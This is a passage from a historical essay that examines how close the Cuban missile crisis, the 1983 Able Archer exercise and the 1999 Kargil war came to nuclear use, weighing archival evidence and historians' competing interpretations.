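On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning a second letter arrived that also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Americans long believed that Khrushchev's colleagues had written the second letter and forced him to go along with it. Historians are now sure that he wrote both. Just after sending the first, he had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that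 suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey.

Most of ExComm wanted to answer only Khrushchev's first letter, but Kennedy kept returning to the missile trade proposed in the second. If the United States invaded Cuba when it could have got the missiles out by giving up some obsolete ones, he said, "then you don't have a very good war".

The formal reply that evening offered only the promise not to invade. Kennedy then sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would also be removed within four to five months, provided Moscow kept this secret. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer within a day. The president also had a former United Nations official ready to have the UN propose the exchange publicly if Khrushchev refused, so that Kennedy could then accept it. He did not need this plan, because Khrushchev agreed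 to the private terms on 28 October.

Robert Kennedy later handed back a Soviet letter that put the Jupiter deal in writing, telling Dobrynin that such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career. After Kennedy's death, Theodore Sorensen, who edited his memoir, removed an explicit reference to the deal. As a result, the public account for years was that Khrushchev had simply given way to American firmness.

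Castro heard about the agreement on the radio and refused to let inspectors into Cuba. Negotiations over the remaining Soviet weapons went on for weeks. According to Blanton, the Soviet envoy avoided leaving nuclear warheads with Castro by citing a law against transferring them. No such law existed, and he cabled Moscow to suggest writing one quickly.

### A plane shot down over Cuba

While the two leaders exchanged letters, other people made decisions that could have wrecked the settlement. Several of the worst moments came on Saturday 27 October.

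That day a Soviet anti-aircraft crew in eastern Cuba tracked a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire at U-2s. But the crew expected an invasion and feared that Anderson's photographs would help the invaders, so they called headquarters for permission to fire. Pliyev was out, and his deputy, Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko, approved the request. The crew fired a missile that destroyed the aircraft and killed Anderson.

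The equipment worked perfectly. The only safeguard was an order from Moscow, and nothing physically stopped the crew from ignoring it. The failure was organisational, though the political crisis had created the fear behind it. Malinovsky told Pliyev that the action had been "too hasty", but he punished no one and presented it to Khrushchev as necessary to stop the Americans photographing Soviet bases.

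The attack on the U-2 made no sense to officials in Washington, because Khrushchev had just proposed a deal. The natural explanation was that Moscow had ordered it. Kennedy had said earlier that he would respond to the loss of a U-2 by attacking the battery responsible, but when the news came, he decided to wait. The Soviet chain of command had failed to prevent the attack, and Kennedy's restraint kept it from escalating.

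### A plane lost over Siberia

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in another U-2 to collect air samples near the North Pole, to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights blinded him, and he lost his way and spent about 90 minutes over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. The Alaskan air defence command sent up F-102 fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles to protect him.

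The U-2 survived partly because it flew at about 70,000 feet and the Soviet fighters could climb only to about 60,000, as the historian Sheldon Stern notes in a review for History News Network. The Soviet and American fighters did not meet. If they had, American pilots armed with nuclear weapons would have entered a dogfight to defend a plane that should not have been there.

Maultsby strayed because of a navigation error, but the organisational failure was more serious. Kennedy and his advisers did not know that the air force was still sending planes close to the Soviet border. The commander of Maultsby's regiment was busy with the flights over Cuba and did not know that the flight had gone astray. According to Dobbs's reconstruction, officers waited an hour and a half before telling McNamara. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that such an intrusion could "push us to a fateful step", since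 a lone aircraft might have looked like the last reconnaissance before an attack.

Dobbs interviewed U-2 pilots and senior officers, and his account of a pilot who got lost explains the known facts about the flight. Stern asks whether the flight might instead have been part of an abandoned plan for a first strike, because the full American report on it is still classified and Rusk seems to have read Kennedy a suspiciously well-prepared explanation, but the evidence for this is very slight.

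### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with 21 ordinary torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. They were diesel boats built for northern waters and had to come up regularly to recharge their batteries. Leaders in Moscow seem not to have realised this, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*. They apparently thought the navy had sent nuclear-powered submarines, which could have made the whole journey under water.

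On 27 October American warships trapped one of the boats, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. Each charge was about as powerful as a hand grenade. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but there is no evidence it reached the submarines. The crew of at least one destroyer wrapped the charges in cardboard so that they would sink further and explode beside the hull. Inside B-59 the temperature was 45 to 50 °C, the batteries were almost flat and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

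Witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, gives his account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He recalled that Savitsky lost his temper while the boat was still submerged, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down. He consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, and decided to surface.

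Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. In a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described American planes that flew 20 to 30 metres above the bridge, dazzled the men there with searchlights and fired cannon past the submarine. A captain might have dived by instinct, he said, and then no one on board would have asked whether the plane had been firing at them or to one side. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo's part in the incident, or his own. But he was openly angry at a newspaper for publishing the story, which he considered an attack on the navy, so his silence is poor evidence that nothing happened.

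Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, gave a third account in 2012. As the National Security Archive reports it, Savitsky came up to the bridge, believed he was under attack, and gave orders to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow ladder. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In this version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

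Plokhy combines parts of these stories. In his account, Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied before the submarine surfaced, then panicked again on the bridge until Arkhipov read an apology that Gary Slaughter, an American officer on the destroyer *Cony*, was flashing by searchlight. Plokhy does not confirm the popular story that the three senior officers voted and Arkhipov cast the deciding "no".

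The firmest conclusion is that Savitsky briefly believed he was at war and wanted his nuclear torpedo ready, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him. How far the order went is uncertain. Ketov was not aboard, and of those who have described the exchange on the bridge, only Arkhipov saw it. Morgan considers the whole crisis a near miss but thinks B-59 came less close to firing than historians used to believe. Savranskaya (2005), however, concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

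Policy, organisation and equipment all contributed to the danger. Khrushchev's government had sent nuclear torpedoes towards a likely blockade, and Kennedy's navy was hunting the submarines that carried them. Moscow had failed to pass on the signals, and the submarines' batteries, cooling and radio links were all inadequate. None of the accounts mentions a coded lock on the torpedo. The safeguard that held was the judgement of Arkhipov, a second senior officer who was aboard only B-59.

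### The warheads Washington did not know about

The Soviet Union sent about 100 short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba in addition to those for the ballistic missiles. Morgan counts 104 and Dobbs 98. Most were for coastal cruise missiles, and the largest of these warheads were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American officials learned of them only in 1992, when a Soviet general who had helped plan the operation mentioned them at a conference in Havana. McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly.

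American leaders could have guessed that the forces defending Cuba had nuclear warheads. On 26 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range rocket launcher and noted that it could fire nuclear weapons. No one followed this up, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept recommending an invasion without assessing what would happen if the defenders had nuclear warheads. Morgan attributes this failure to wishful thinking by men who already wanted to invade.

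Soviet troops commanded by a major had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo. The missiles had no locks, so a lieutenant and a few technicians could have launched them. Pliyev may at first have had authority to use the short-range weapons against a landing, although Radchenko and Zubok doubt it. From the night of 22 October, the only safeguard was Khrushchev's order to wait for Moscow's permission.

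During an invasion, some of his officers might have fired without permission, as the shooting down of Anderson's plane suggests, and American bombing could have cut their communications with headquarters. Others might not have fought at all. Statsenko reported after the crisis that his men had been ready to carry out any order, but Plokhy found less heroic remarks in the files of the KGB, the Soviet security service. *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book* (Saradzhyan, 2021) quotes an officer who said on the voyage to Cuba that the best thing to do on meeting Americans was to surrender.

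Sending these weapons and hiding them were both policy decisions. If they were meant to deter an invasion, keeping them secret made them useless, because Kennedy could not take account of weapons he did not know about.

### Skill, luck or an exaggerated danger

The White House seems to have had less control over the crisis than Kennedy's aides claimed when they described the outcome as a triumph of management. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked there, called the president's handling "brilliantly controlled" and "matchlessly calibrated", but some of what ExComm believed was wrong. McNamara told Kennedy that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba, when there were about 43,000 troops. Orders also travelled slowly, because an overloaded American communications system delayed emergency messages by four hours.

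But Kennedy made several good decisions. He chose the slower option, held back after Anderson's death and gave Khrushchev something to show for a retreat. Robert Kennedy believed that if any of half a dozen ExComm members had been president, there would very likely have been a catastrophic war. He was not neutral, but many of those advisers did argue for bombing. A HistoryNet reviewer similarly argues, against Plokhy, that folly did not lead to war because both leaders negotiated their way out.

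Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". The historian Martin Sherwin went further and argued that the world escaped a global nuclear war because chance had put Arkhipov on a particular submarine. That argument is too strong because it assumes three things that are possible but not certain: that Savitsky would otherwise have fired, that the torpedo would have worked, and that one nuclear explosion at sea would have led to a general war.

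Voorhees, by contrast, argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020) that much of the threatening language was posturing and that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ever intended to start a nuclear war. He compares the crisis to the Berlin confrontation of October 1961, when some 60 Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie until the two leaders quietly arranged to withdraw them. In his account, they also personally controlled the key decisions in 1962, and they settled quickly because they could overrule their advisers and allies and because both feared nuclear war.

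Much of the evidence on the leaders' intentions supports him. Khrushchev turned his ships around at once and forbade nuclear use without his permission. Kennedy refused to retaliate for Anderson and prepared to make the missile trade publicly if necessary. Stern, who has listened to hundreds of hours of White House recordings and helped Voorhees find a publisher, agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war.

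But Stern thinks Voorhees greatly exaggerates how much the leaders could control. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio link to the Kremlin, so it sent coded messages by commercial telegram. These could take 8 to 12 hours to arrive, and the bicycle couriers who collected them sometimes stopped for a snack. Voorhees also presumes that Savitsky understood the American depth-charge signals, but there is no sign that anyone had told him about them. Neither leader controlled Castro, who urged Khrushchev at the height of the crisis to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba.

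The danger depends largely on what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused his terms on 28 October. Morgan believes he would have ordered air strikes and an invasion within days, and that Soviet troops would probably have used nuclear weapons against the landing. Kennedy had told the military to be ready by 29 or 30 October. But he had also prepared the public trade, and in the recordings he argues for it against most of his advisers, which suggests he would have tried it first. An invasion was therefore less likely than Morgan believes, but still a real possibility. Losing another plane or two might have made it very hard for Kennedy to keep waiting.

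Voorhees is persuasive about deliberate nuclear use, which neither leader wanted, but much less so about inadvertent use. Both men already feared nuclear war before the crisis, and that fear did not prevent the crisis.

### How much would safer weapons have helped?

Suppose that in October 1962 every nuclear weapon had carried a reliable coded lock, and that radios, batteries and navigation had all worked.

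| Event | What this would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Nothing, because the missile was conventional and worked | Pressure on Kennedy to retaliate |
| U-2 over Siberia | Probably the intrusion, and any nuclear shot by a fighter pilot | Routine flights near the border of an alarmed rival |
| B-59 | Unauthorised use of the nuclear torpedo, and perhaps the captain's belief that war had begun | A hunted submarine with 21 ordinary torpedoes and permission to answer an attack |
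| Short-range warheads in Cuba | A launch by local officers acting alone | An invasion planned in ignorance of the warheads, and Khrushchev's power to release the codes |

Locks on the nuclear weapons would have made the crisis considerably safer. On 27 October, the most direct way for a nuclear explosion to happen was for junior or middle-ranking officers to use the weapons they held, and locks would have prevented most such cases. The leaders understood this part of the danger least.

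Locks on the nuclear weapons would not have changed Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles, Kennedy's campaign against Castro, the blockade or the plans for an invasion. If American troops had landed, Khrushchev would have had to choose between releasing the codes and letting the Americans overrun his army. Safer weapons would have removed much of the risk of unauthorized nuclear use but little of the risk of war between the two governments, and a war in Cuba was the most likely reason for either leader to authorize a nuclear strike.

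## Did the Able Archer exercise of 1983 bring the world close to nuclear war?

Current evidence suggests that the exercise probably did not bring the world close to nuclear war. No known document shows Soviet leaders considering a nuclear strike during it, and several well-placed Soviet officers later denied that anyone had expected an attack. But Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared for war, some apparently with nuclear weapons, and an American officer had to decide whether to recommend that US forces do the same. Faulty equipment contributed very little to the danger.

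### Why Moscow was nervous

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and increased military spending. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced research on a missile shield. Miles writes that Soviet-bloc analysts feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and that the shield would stop the few that survived, so the Soviet Union would lose its second-strike capability. This was a fear about the future, since Reagan himself guessed that the shield might take 20 years or more.

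The Pershing II missile was a more immediate worry. NATO planned to start deploying it in West Germany at the end of 1983, in answer to the SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had already aimed at Western Europe. The United States gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists believed it could fly 2,500 kilometres, which was far enough. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they probably expected about eight minutes' warning of an attack on Moscow, compared with about 30 for a missile fired from the United States.

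The board thought that no more than three Soviet politicians could authorise a nuclear launch, so an attack that killed a few men in Moscow might prevent any retaliation. In October 1983 Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, told his colleagues in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that the new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike".

American forces had also been testing Soviet defences. Warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards the border and turned back at the last moment. In the spring of 1983 navy planes made a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island north of Japan. According to an official American history quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), the flights towards the border "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

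Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft that entered Soviet territory again. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet controllers thought they were tracking an American spy plane, and one had been in the area. Reagan's officials insisted that nobody could have made such a mistake.

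Andropov had run the KGB for 15 years before he became the Soviet leader in November 1982. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting. In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that miscalculation could lead to war. By the autumn he was gravely ill and no longer appeared in public.

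### A rehearsal of nuclear release

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In 1983 the series included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). The series ended with Able Archer, which mainly involved headquarters staffs.

In the script, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they attacked West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO staffs then practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing the orders down. They simulated limited strikes on Eastern Europe and, when these failed to stop the invasion, an all-out attack.

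Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November. A British intelligence report of March 1984 gives 2–11 November, probably because it counts the preliminary messages. According to that report, reprinted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the transition from conventional to nuclear war for the 1983 exercise. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest level. In 1983, messages moved them from normal readiness through each stage of alert. A Soviet officer listening in would have heard the steps NATO would take to go to war, in the correct order.

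The advisory board learned that American crews had practised taxiing aircraft out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads on board. But Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all stayed out of the exercise, on instructions from the National Security Council, so that it would look like a rehearsal.

### Project RYaN

Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. The KGB called the effort Project RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". At secret meetings in March and May that year, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Many senior Soviet officials remembered June 1941, when Germany had caught their army unprepared.

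Early warning mattered more because Soviet plans allowed for pre-emption. Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, recalled a 1983 exercise in which Soviet forces practised attacking first after receiving reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack.

KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs of a coming attack, such as unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, expanded blood drives, farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers and museums closing to evacuate their collections. Other signs were more sensible, such as activity at missile depots. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in the West a directive with 20 tasks, some of which required a report at least every two weeks. The directive warned that an attack might be disguised as manoeuvres or training.

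The KGB expected computers to turn all this into a warning. Jones and colleagues describe a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, which the KGB used to compare Soviet strength with American strength. By this measure, Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984. KGB analysts treated the measure of strength as a sign of intent because they assumed that the United States might attack once it was decisively superior, and better programming would not have corrected that assumption.

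KGB stations also had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and headquarters could then read the reports as confirmation of its fears. Many intelligence professionals had no faith in the project. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks and thought a Soviet system would deserve the same scepticism.

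Miles argues that RYaN could not have caused a war scare because it was still a research project. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be made. The services kept arguing about which indicators to include and did not agree on a final list of 292 until 1986. Miles concludes that nobody would have launched a nuclear strike on RYaN's evidence.

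That is persuasive about the computer. But the National Security Archive points out that Kryuchkov also told Wolf that month that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. The reporting network was therefore working during Able Archer, even if the analysis was not. A steady supply of alarming reports could have affected how leaders saw a NATO exercise even if they did not trust the computer.

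### The evidence of alarm

The story of a near-war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which) Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. In his account, KGB headquarters feared that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. He defected in 1985, and Miles shows that most later accounts of a near-war rely on him, directly or through other accounts.

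No one has found the telegram, and KGB officers who were then in Washington did not remember seeing it. The historian Mark Kramer, whose work Miles draws on, thinks that KGB agents passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. This is plausible but still a guess. Documents from Ukrainian and German archives have since confirmed much of what Gordievsky said about RYaN, including Andropov's speech of May 1981, but he is the only witness to the telegram. He also told his debriefers that he had never believed in the threat and that the campaign might have been a political ploy.

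The military evidence does not depend on him, because he knew nothing about a Soviet alert. It comes from *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) by Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. On 5 November he read an American report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming pod because the load had unexpectedly unbalanced its aircraft. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading weapons for a real war, in a combination they had never carried before.

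On 2 December the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, issued a second, more secret report on the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. All its units had joined the alert on the orders of the head of the Soviet air force, and their measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Perroots wrote his memorandum as he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and it prompted the advisory board's investigation. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. Jones and colleagues summarise further details from the board's 94-page report. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Commanders also grounded nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November,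 probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

The board wrote that Washington might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. It said Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. Elsewhere it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it did not find that war had almost broken out.

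The board mainly criticized the American intelligence community. In May 1984 analysts had declared that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles, and reasoned that if Soviet leaders had feared an attack, they would have alerted much more than selected air units. The board objected that the analysts had little intelligence on what Soviet leaders thought. The analysts had also assumed that a unit's readiness was unchanged when they had no information about it.

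Later testimony supports the second objection. Viktor Yesin's SS-20 forces also went on alert, and Miles himself reports that some intercontinental missile bases raised their readiness and practised launches. But he adds that commanders told the crews there to expect a higher risk of attack because of the national holiday on 7 November, and did not mention Able Archer.

The board wanted analysts to give a president several explanations of such behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, or real fear. It also wanted them to estimate how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This is sensible advice for someone who has to act without knowing the truth. Under it, officials should prepare for real Soviet fear even if that is the less likely explanation, so the board's concern is not itself evidence that the fear was real.

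### The evidence of calm

Miles worked largely in the archives of Moscow's former allies, which are much more open than Russia's. He found that these allies knew what to expect. An East German military paper described the script in advance, including the use of nuclear weapons, and explained that this served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer.

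Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. The Soviet General Staff monitored the test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. There is no good evidence that the new message formats weakened that confidence, though they could have. Six weeks earlier, the General Staff had quickly accepted Petrov's judgement that a missile warning was false, and Miles also takes this as a sign that it did not expect an attack.

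The Politburo, the top Soviet committee, met on 15 and 24 November and did not discuss the exercise. The first meeting was about domestic matters, and at the second, members decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. After Soviet forces shot down the airliner in September, the Politburo had held an emergency meeting without Andropov. Miles argues that it would surely have met urgently again if it had feared a nuclear attack.

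The National Security Archive replies that Andropov summoned generals and ministers to his hospital bedside and made the important decisions there. His security detail remembered no emergency visits during the exercise. The question remains open because the most relevant Russian files are still closed and a few men could have discussed an alert without keeping minutes.

The Politburo's silence is better evidence against a pre-emptive strike, because Miles says one would have required its members' involvement. But the advisory board believed that if time was short, the general secretary could order a launch alone or with the defence minister. Andropov and Ustinov, who held those posts in November 1983, both died in 1984, before historians could interview them.

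The timing of the alert also seems to favour Miles. By his account, the Warsaw Pact ended it on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved to nuclear weapons. Commanders who suspected that the exercise hid a real attack would hardly have relaxed then. But the date is uncertain, and a difference of one or two days could undo this argument. American photographs from about 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany, and the ban on flights apparently lasted until the 10th. The title of the American report on the 4th Air Army includes the dates 2–11 November, but these may be the dates of the exercise rather than the alert.

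Both camps quote many of the same witnesses, sometimes selectively. Miles ends two quotations just before the speaker expresses doubt. He omits the words "Maybe I am wrong" after Andropov's remark about checkmate. He also quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise, but in the interview published by the National Security Archive, Yesin goes on to admit that they could not completely rule out a real strike. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, wrote that Soviet leaders did not expect a surprise attack, though he named Andropov as the probable exception.

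Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy head of the General Staff, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications" and said he did not remember Able Archer. But he did remember Autumn Forge, the larger series that included it, as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Soviet officers generally used the name Autumn Forge for the whole series, so some who said they had never heard of Able Archer may have followed it closely.

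Jones and his colleagues at the National Security Archive make too much of an article that Ustinov published in the party newspaper *Pravda* on 19 November. Ustinov wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments for an attack. The archive's researchers treat this as an admission of alarm, but the West German parliament was about to vote on the Pershing II, so Ustinov had an obvious reason to make NATO look dangerous.

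### Fear, preparation and pre-emption

Much of this dispute comes from conflating what Soviet leaders feared, what their forces prepared for, and whether the leaders considered striking first. The leaders may have feared an American first strike in general without expecting one that week, and some of their forces may have prepared for an attack that the leaders thought unlikely. Neither the fear nor the preparations would show that the leaders considered striking first.

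Soviet leaders' general fear of the United States is well established. Andropov described the danger to his own officers in secret, which is difficult to explain as propaganda for the West, and American analysts concluded in 1985 that Moscow had probably not meant the KGB's directives to leak. Soviet leaders mostly feared what the United States might do once it had a larger military lead. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, judged in January 1984 that they were not very nervous about a confrontation soon but were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years. The fear also varied among Soviet officials. Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the General Staff, remembered great tension in 1983 but no sense of an immediate threat, and he thought the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand.

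Some Soviet units also clearly prepared for war. Miles accepts that individual military districts took "certain steps" and mainly disputes what they meant. Armed aircraft on 30 minutes' notice could have been meant to strike first, to retaliate, to guard against an attack over the holiday or to show NATO that Moscow was watching. The published evidence does not show which purpose they served.

There is almost no evidence that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike. The National Security Archive, which argues that the war scare was real, concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. The advisory board mentions an intelligence report that many Soviet officials in Andropov's time discussed a desperate first strike to "level the playing field", but it does not name the officials or connect the discussions to Able Archer.

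Soviet officers who compared 1983 with the Cuban missile crisis thought 1983 was less tense. Gely Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev, could recall no tenser period since 1962 but did not fear that war was imminent. Yesin, who had served in Cuba during the missile crisis, thought tension was lower during Able Archer. There was hardly any tension on the Western side. The exercise did not appear in the president's daily intelligence briefing, and Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later could not remember hearing about it. Able Archer was therefore at most a one-sided crisis, and may not have been one even for the Soviet leadership.

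Even so, the lack of any discussion of pre-emption does not show what Soviet leaders would have done if the warning signs had grown. Soviet doctrine strongly favoured striking first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent. A leader who did not expect an attack on 5 November could have changed his mind by the 8th if American aircraft had begun to arm as well.

### The pages removed from the official history

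American officials have made part of this record harder to find. In February 2021 State Department historians published Perroots's memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The National Security Archive sued the CIA for its copy of the original because the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently lost its own. In October 2022 a federal judge let the CIA withhold it, even though the text was already public. By then the volume was no longer on the State Department's website.

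The volume returned in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, without 15 pages on Able Archer. Jones reported the removal in the *Washington Post* that November, in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. A State Department spokesperson told him the department had acted because of the lawsuit and was not required to tell the public. Jones and a colleague compared the online volumes with archived copies and found no other deletion of this kind.

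The missing pages, which the National Security Archive has posted, contain Perroots's memorandum, a CIA reply, a note of an interview with McFarlane and a commentary by the State Department's historians. The historians wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted" to Able Archer differently than it had to earlier exercises. They thought it was unclear whether the Soviets really believed an attack was coming.

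In their reply, two CIA officials called the alert "worrisome" but found nothing in the memorandum that changed the agency's overall judgement. They suggested that Andropov might have encouraged fear of the West to win the military's support for his rise to power. McFarlane recalled that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that the United States should ignore them either way. But Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no such intention.

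The removed pages contain no evidence that a launch was near, and anyone can still read them, so their removal is a poor reason to suspect that the danger was greater than historians think. But the removal does damage trust in an official record that was already sparse.

### The alert that Perroots did not recommend

When Perroots learned of the Soviet alert on 5 November, he told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether he should raise the readiness of American forces in earnest. Perroots advised watching the situation carefully but said the evidence did not justify a real alert. Minter left his forces as they were, and the Soviet units later returned to normal.

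This decision matters even if Miles is right that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise. The Soviet alert was real, and American intelligence had detected it. If Minter had armed his own aircraft, Soviet observers would have been watching more than an exercise, and Rupp's reassuring reports would have been out of date. Gordievsky said that KGB analysts expected the West to attack from State Orange, the alert level that NATO's forces were then simulating. Through this security dilemma, each side could have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack, even if nobody in Moscow had believed in a surprise attack at the start.

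An alert would still have been far from war. Both governments had raised alerts before without fighting, and leaders in Washington and Moscow would have had chances to stop the escalation. Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close to war the two sides came "or even if that was a possibility at all". But the CIA officials who answered him agreed that another officer in his place might have recommended an alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

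The advisory board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear a first strike, and he did not know about the nuclear preparations in the 4th Air Army. The interception had succeeded, but the report came too late to help him, partly because its source was sensitive. This was a failure of organisation, and correcting it might have made things worse. Perroots wrote that if he had known in November what he learned later, he was not sure what he would have advised. With more complete intelligence, he would have known that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons, but not necessarily that they were doing so because they were worried about what he might do.

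## Why did India and Pakistan fight at Kargil a year after their nuclear tests, and how near was nuclear use?

India and Pakistan fought at Kargil because a few Pakistani generals believed they could seize Indian-held mountains in Kashmir and keep them. Unlike Able Archer, which at most frightened people, this war killed more than 1,000 soldiers. Pakistan may well have readied some nuclear missiles, but nobody has shown that either government considered firing them. President Bill Clinton came to think the world was closer to nuclear war than it had been in 1962, but the public evidence does not support so strong a claim.

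### From Lahore to the mountains

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, when British rule ended and Pakistan became a separate homeland for the subcontinent's Muslims. Most Kashmiris were Muslim, but their ruler made Kashmir part of India. Pakistan considers this illegal and fought India over the territory in 1947–48 and 1965. A ceasefire boundary, the Line of Control, has divided Kashmir since 1972. From around 1990, Pakistan armed and trained insurgents on the Indian side.

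In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices and Pakistan answered with six. Relations then briefly improved. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore, where he and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, signed agreements meant to reduce nuclear risks. Vajpayee led a Hindu nationalist party, but he visited a monument to the idea of Pakistan and declared that India wished the country well. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly writes in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008) that Vajpayee's government was so encouraged that it lowered its alert level along the border.

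Pakistan's army was already preparing the incursion. Both armies usually left their highest posts in autumn and returned in spring. That winter, Pakistani troops moved into posts the Indians had left. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, according to Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). From peaks of 14,000 to 16,000 feet they could threaten the road that supplied Indian forces in the Ladakh region and on the Siachen Glacier, which India had occupied in 1984.

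### Four generals and a prime minister

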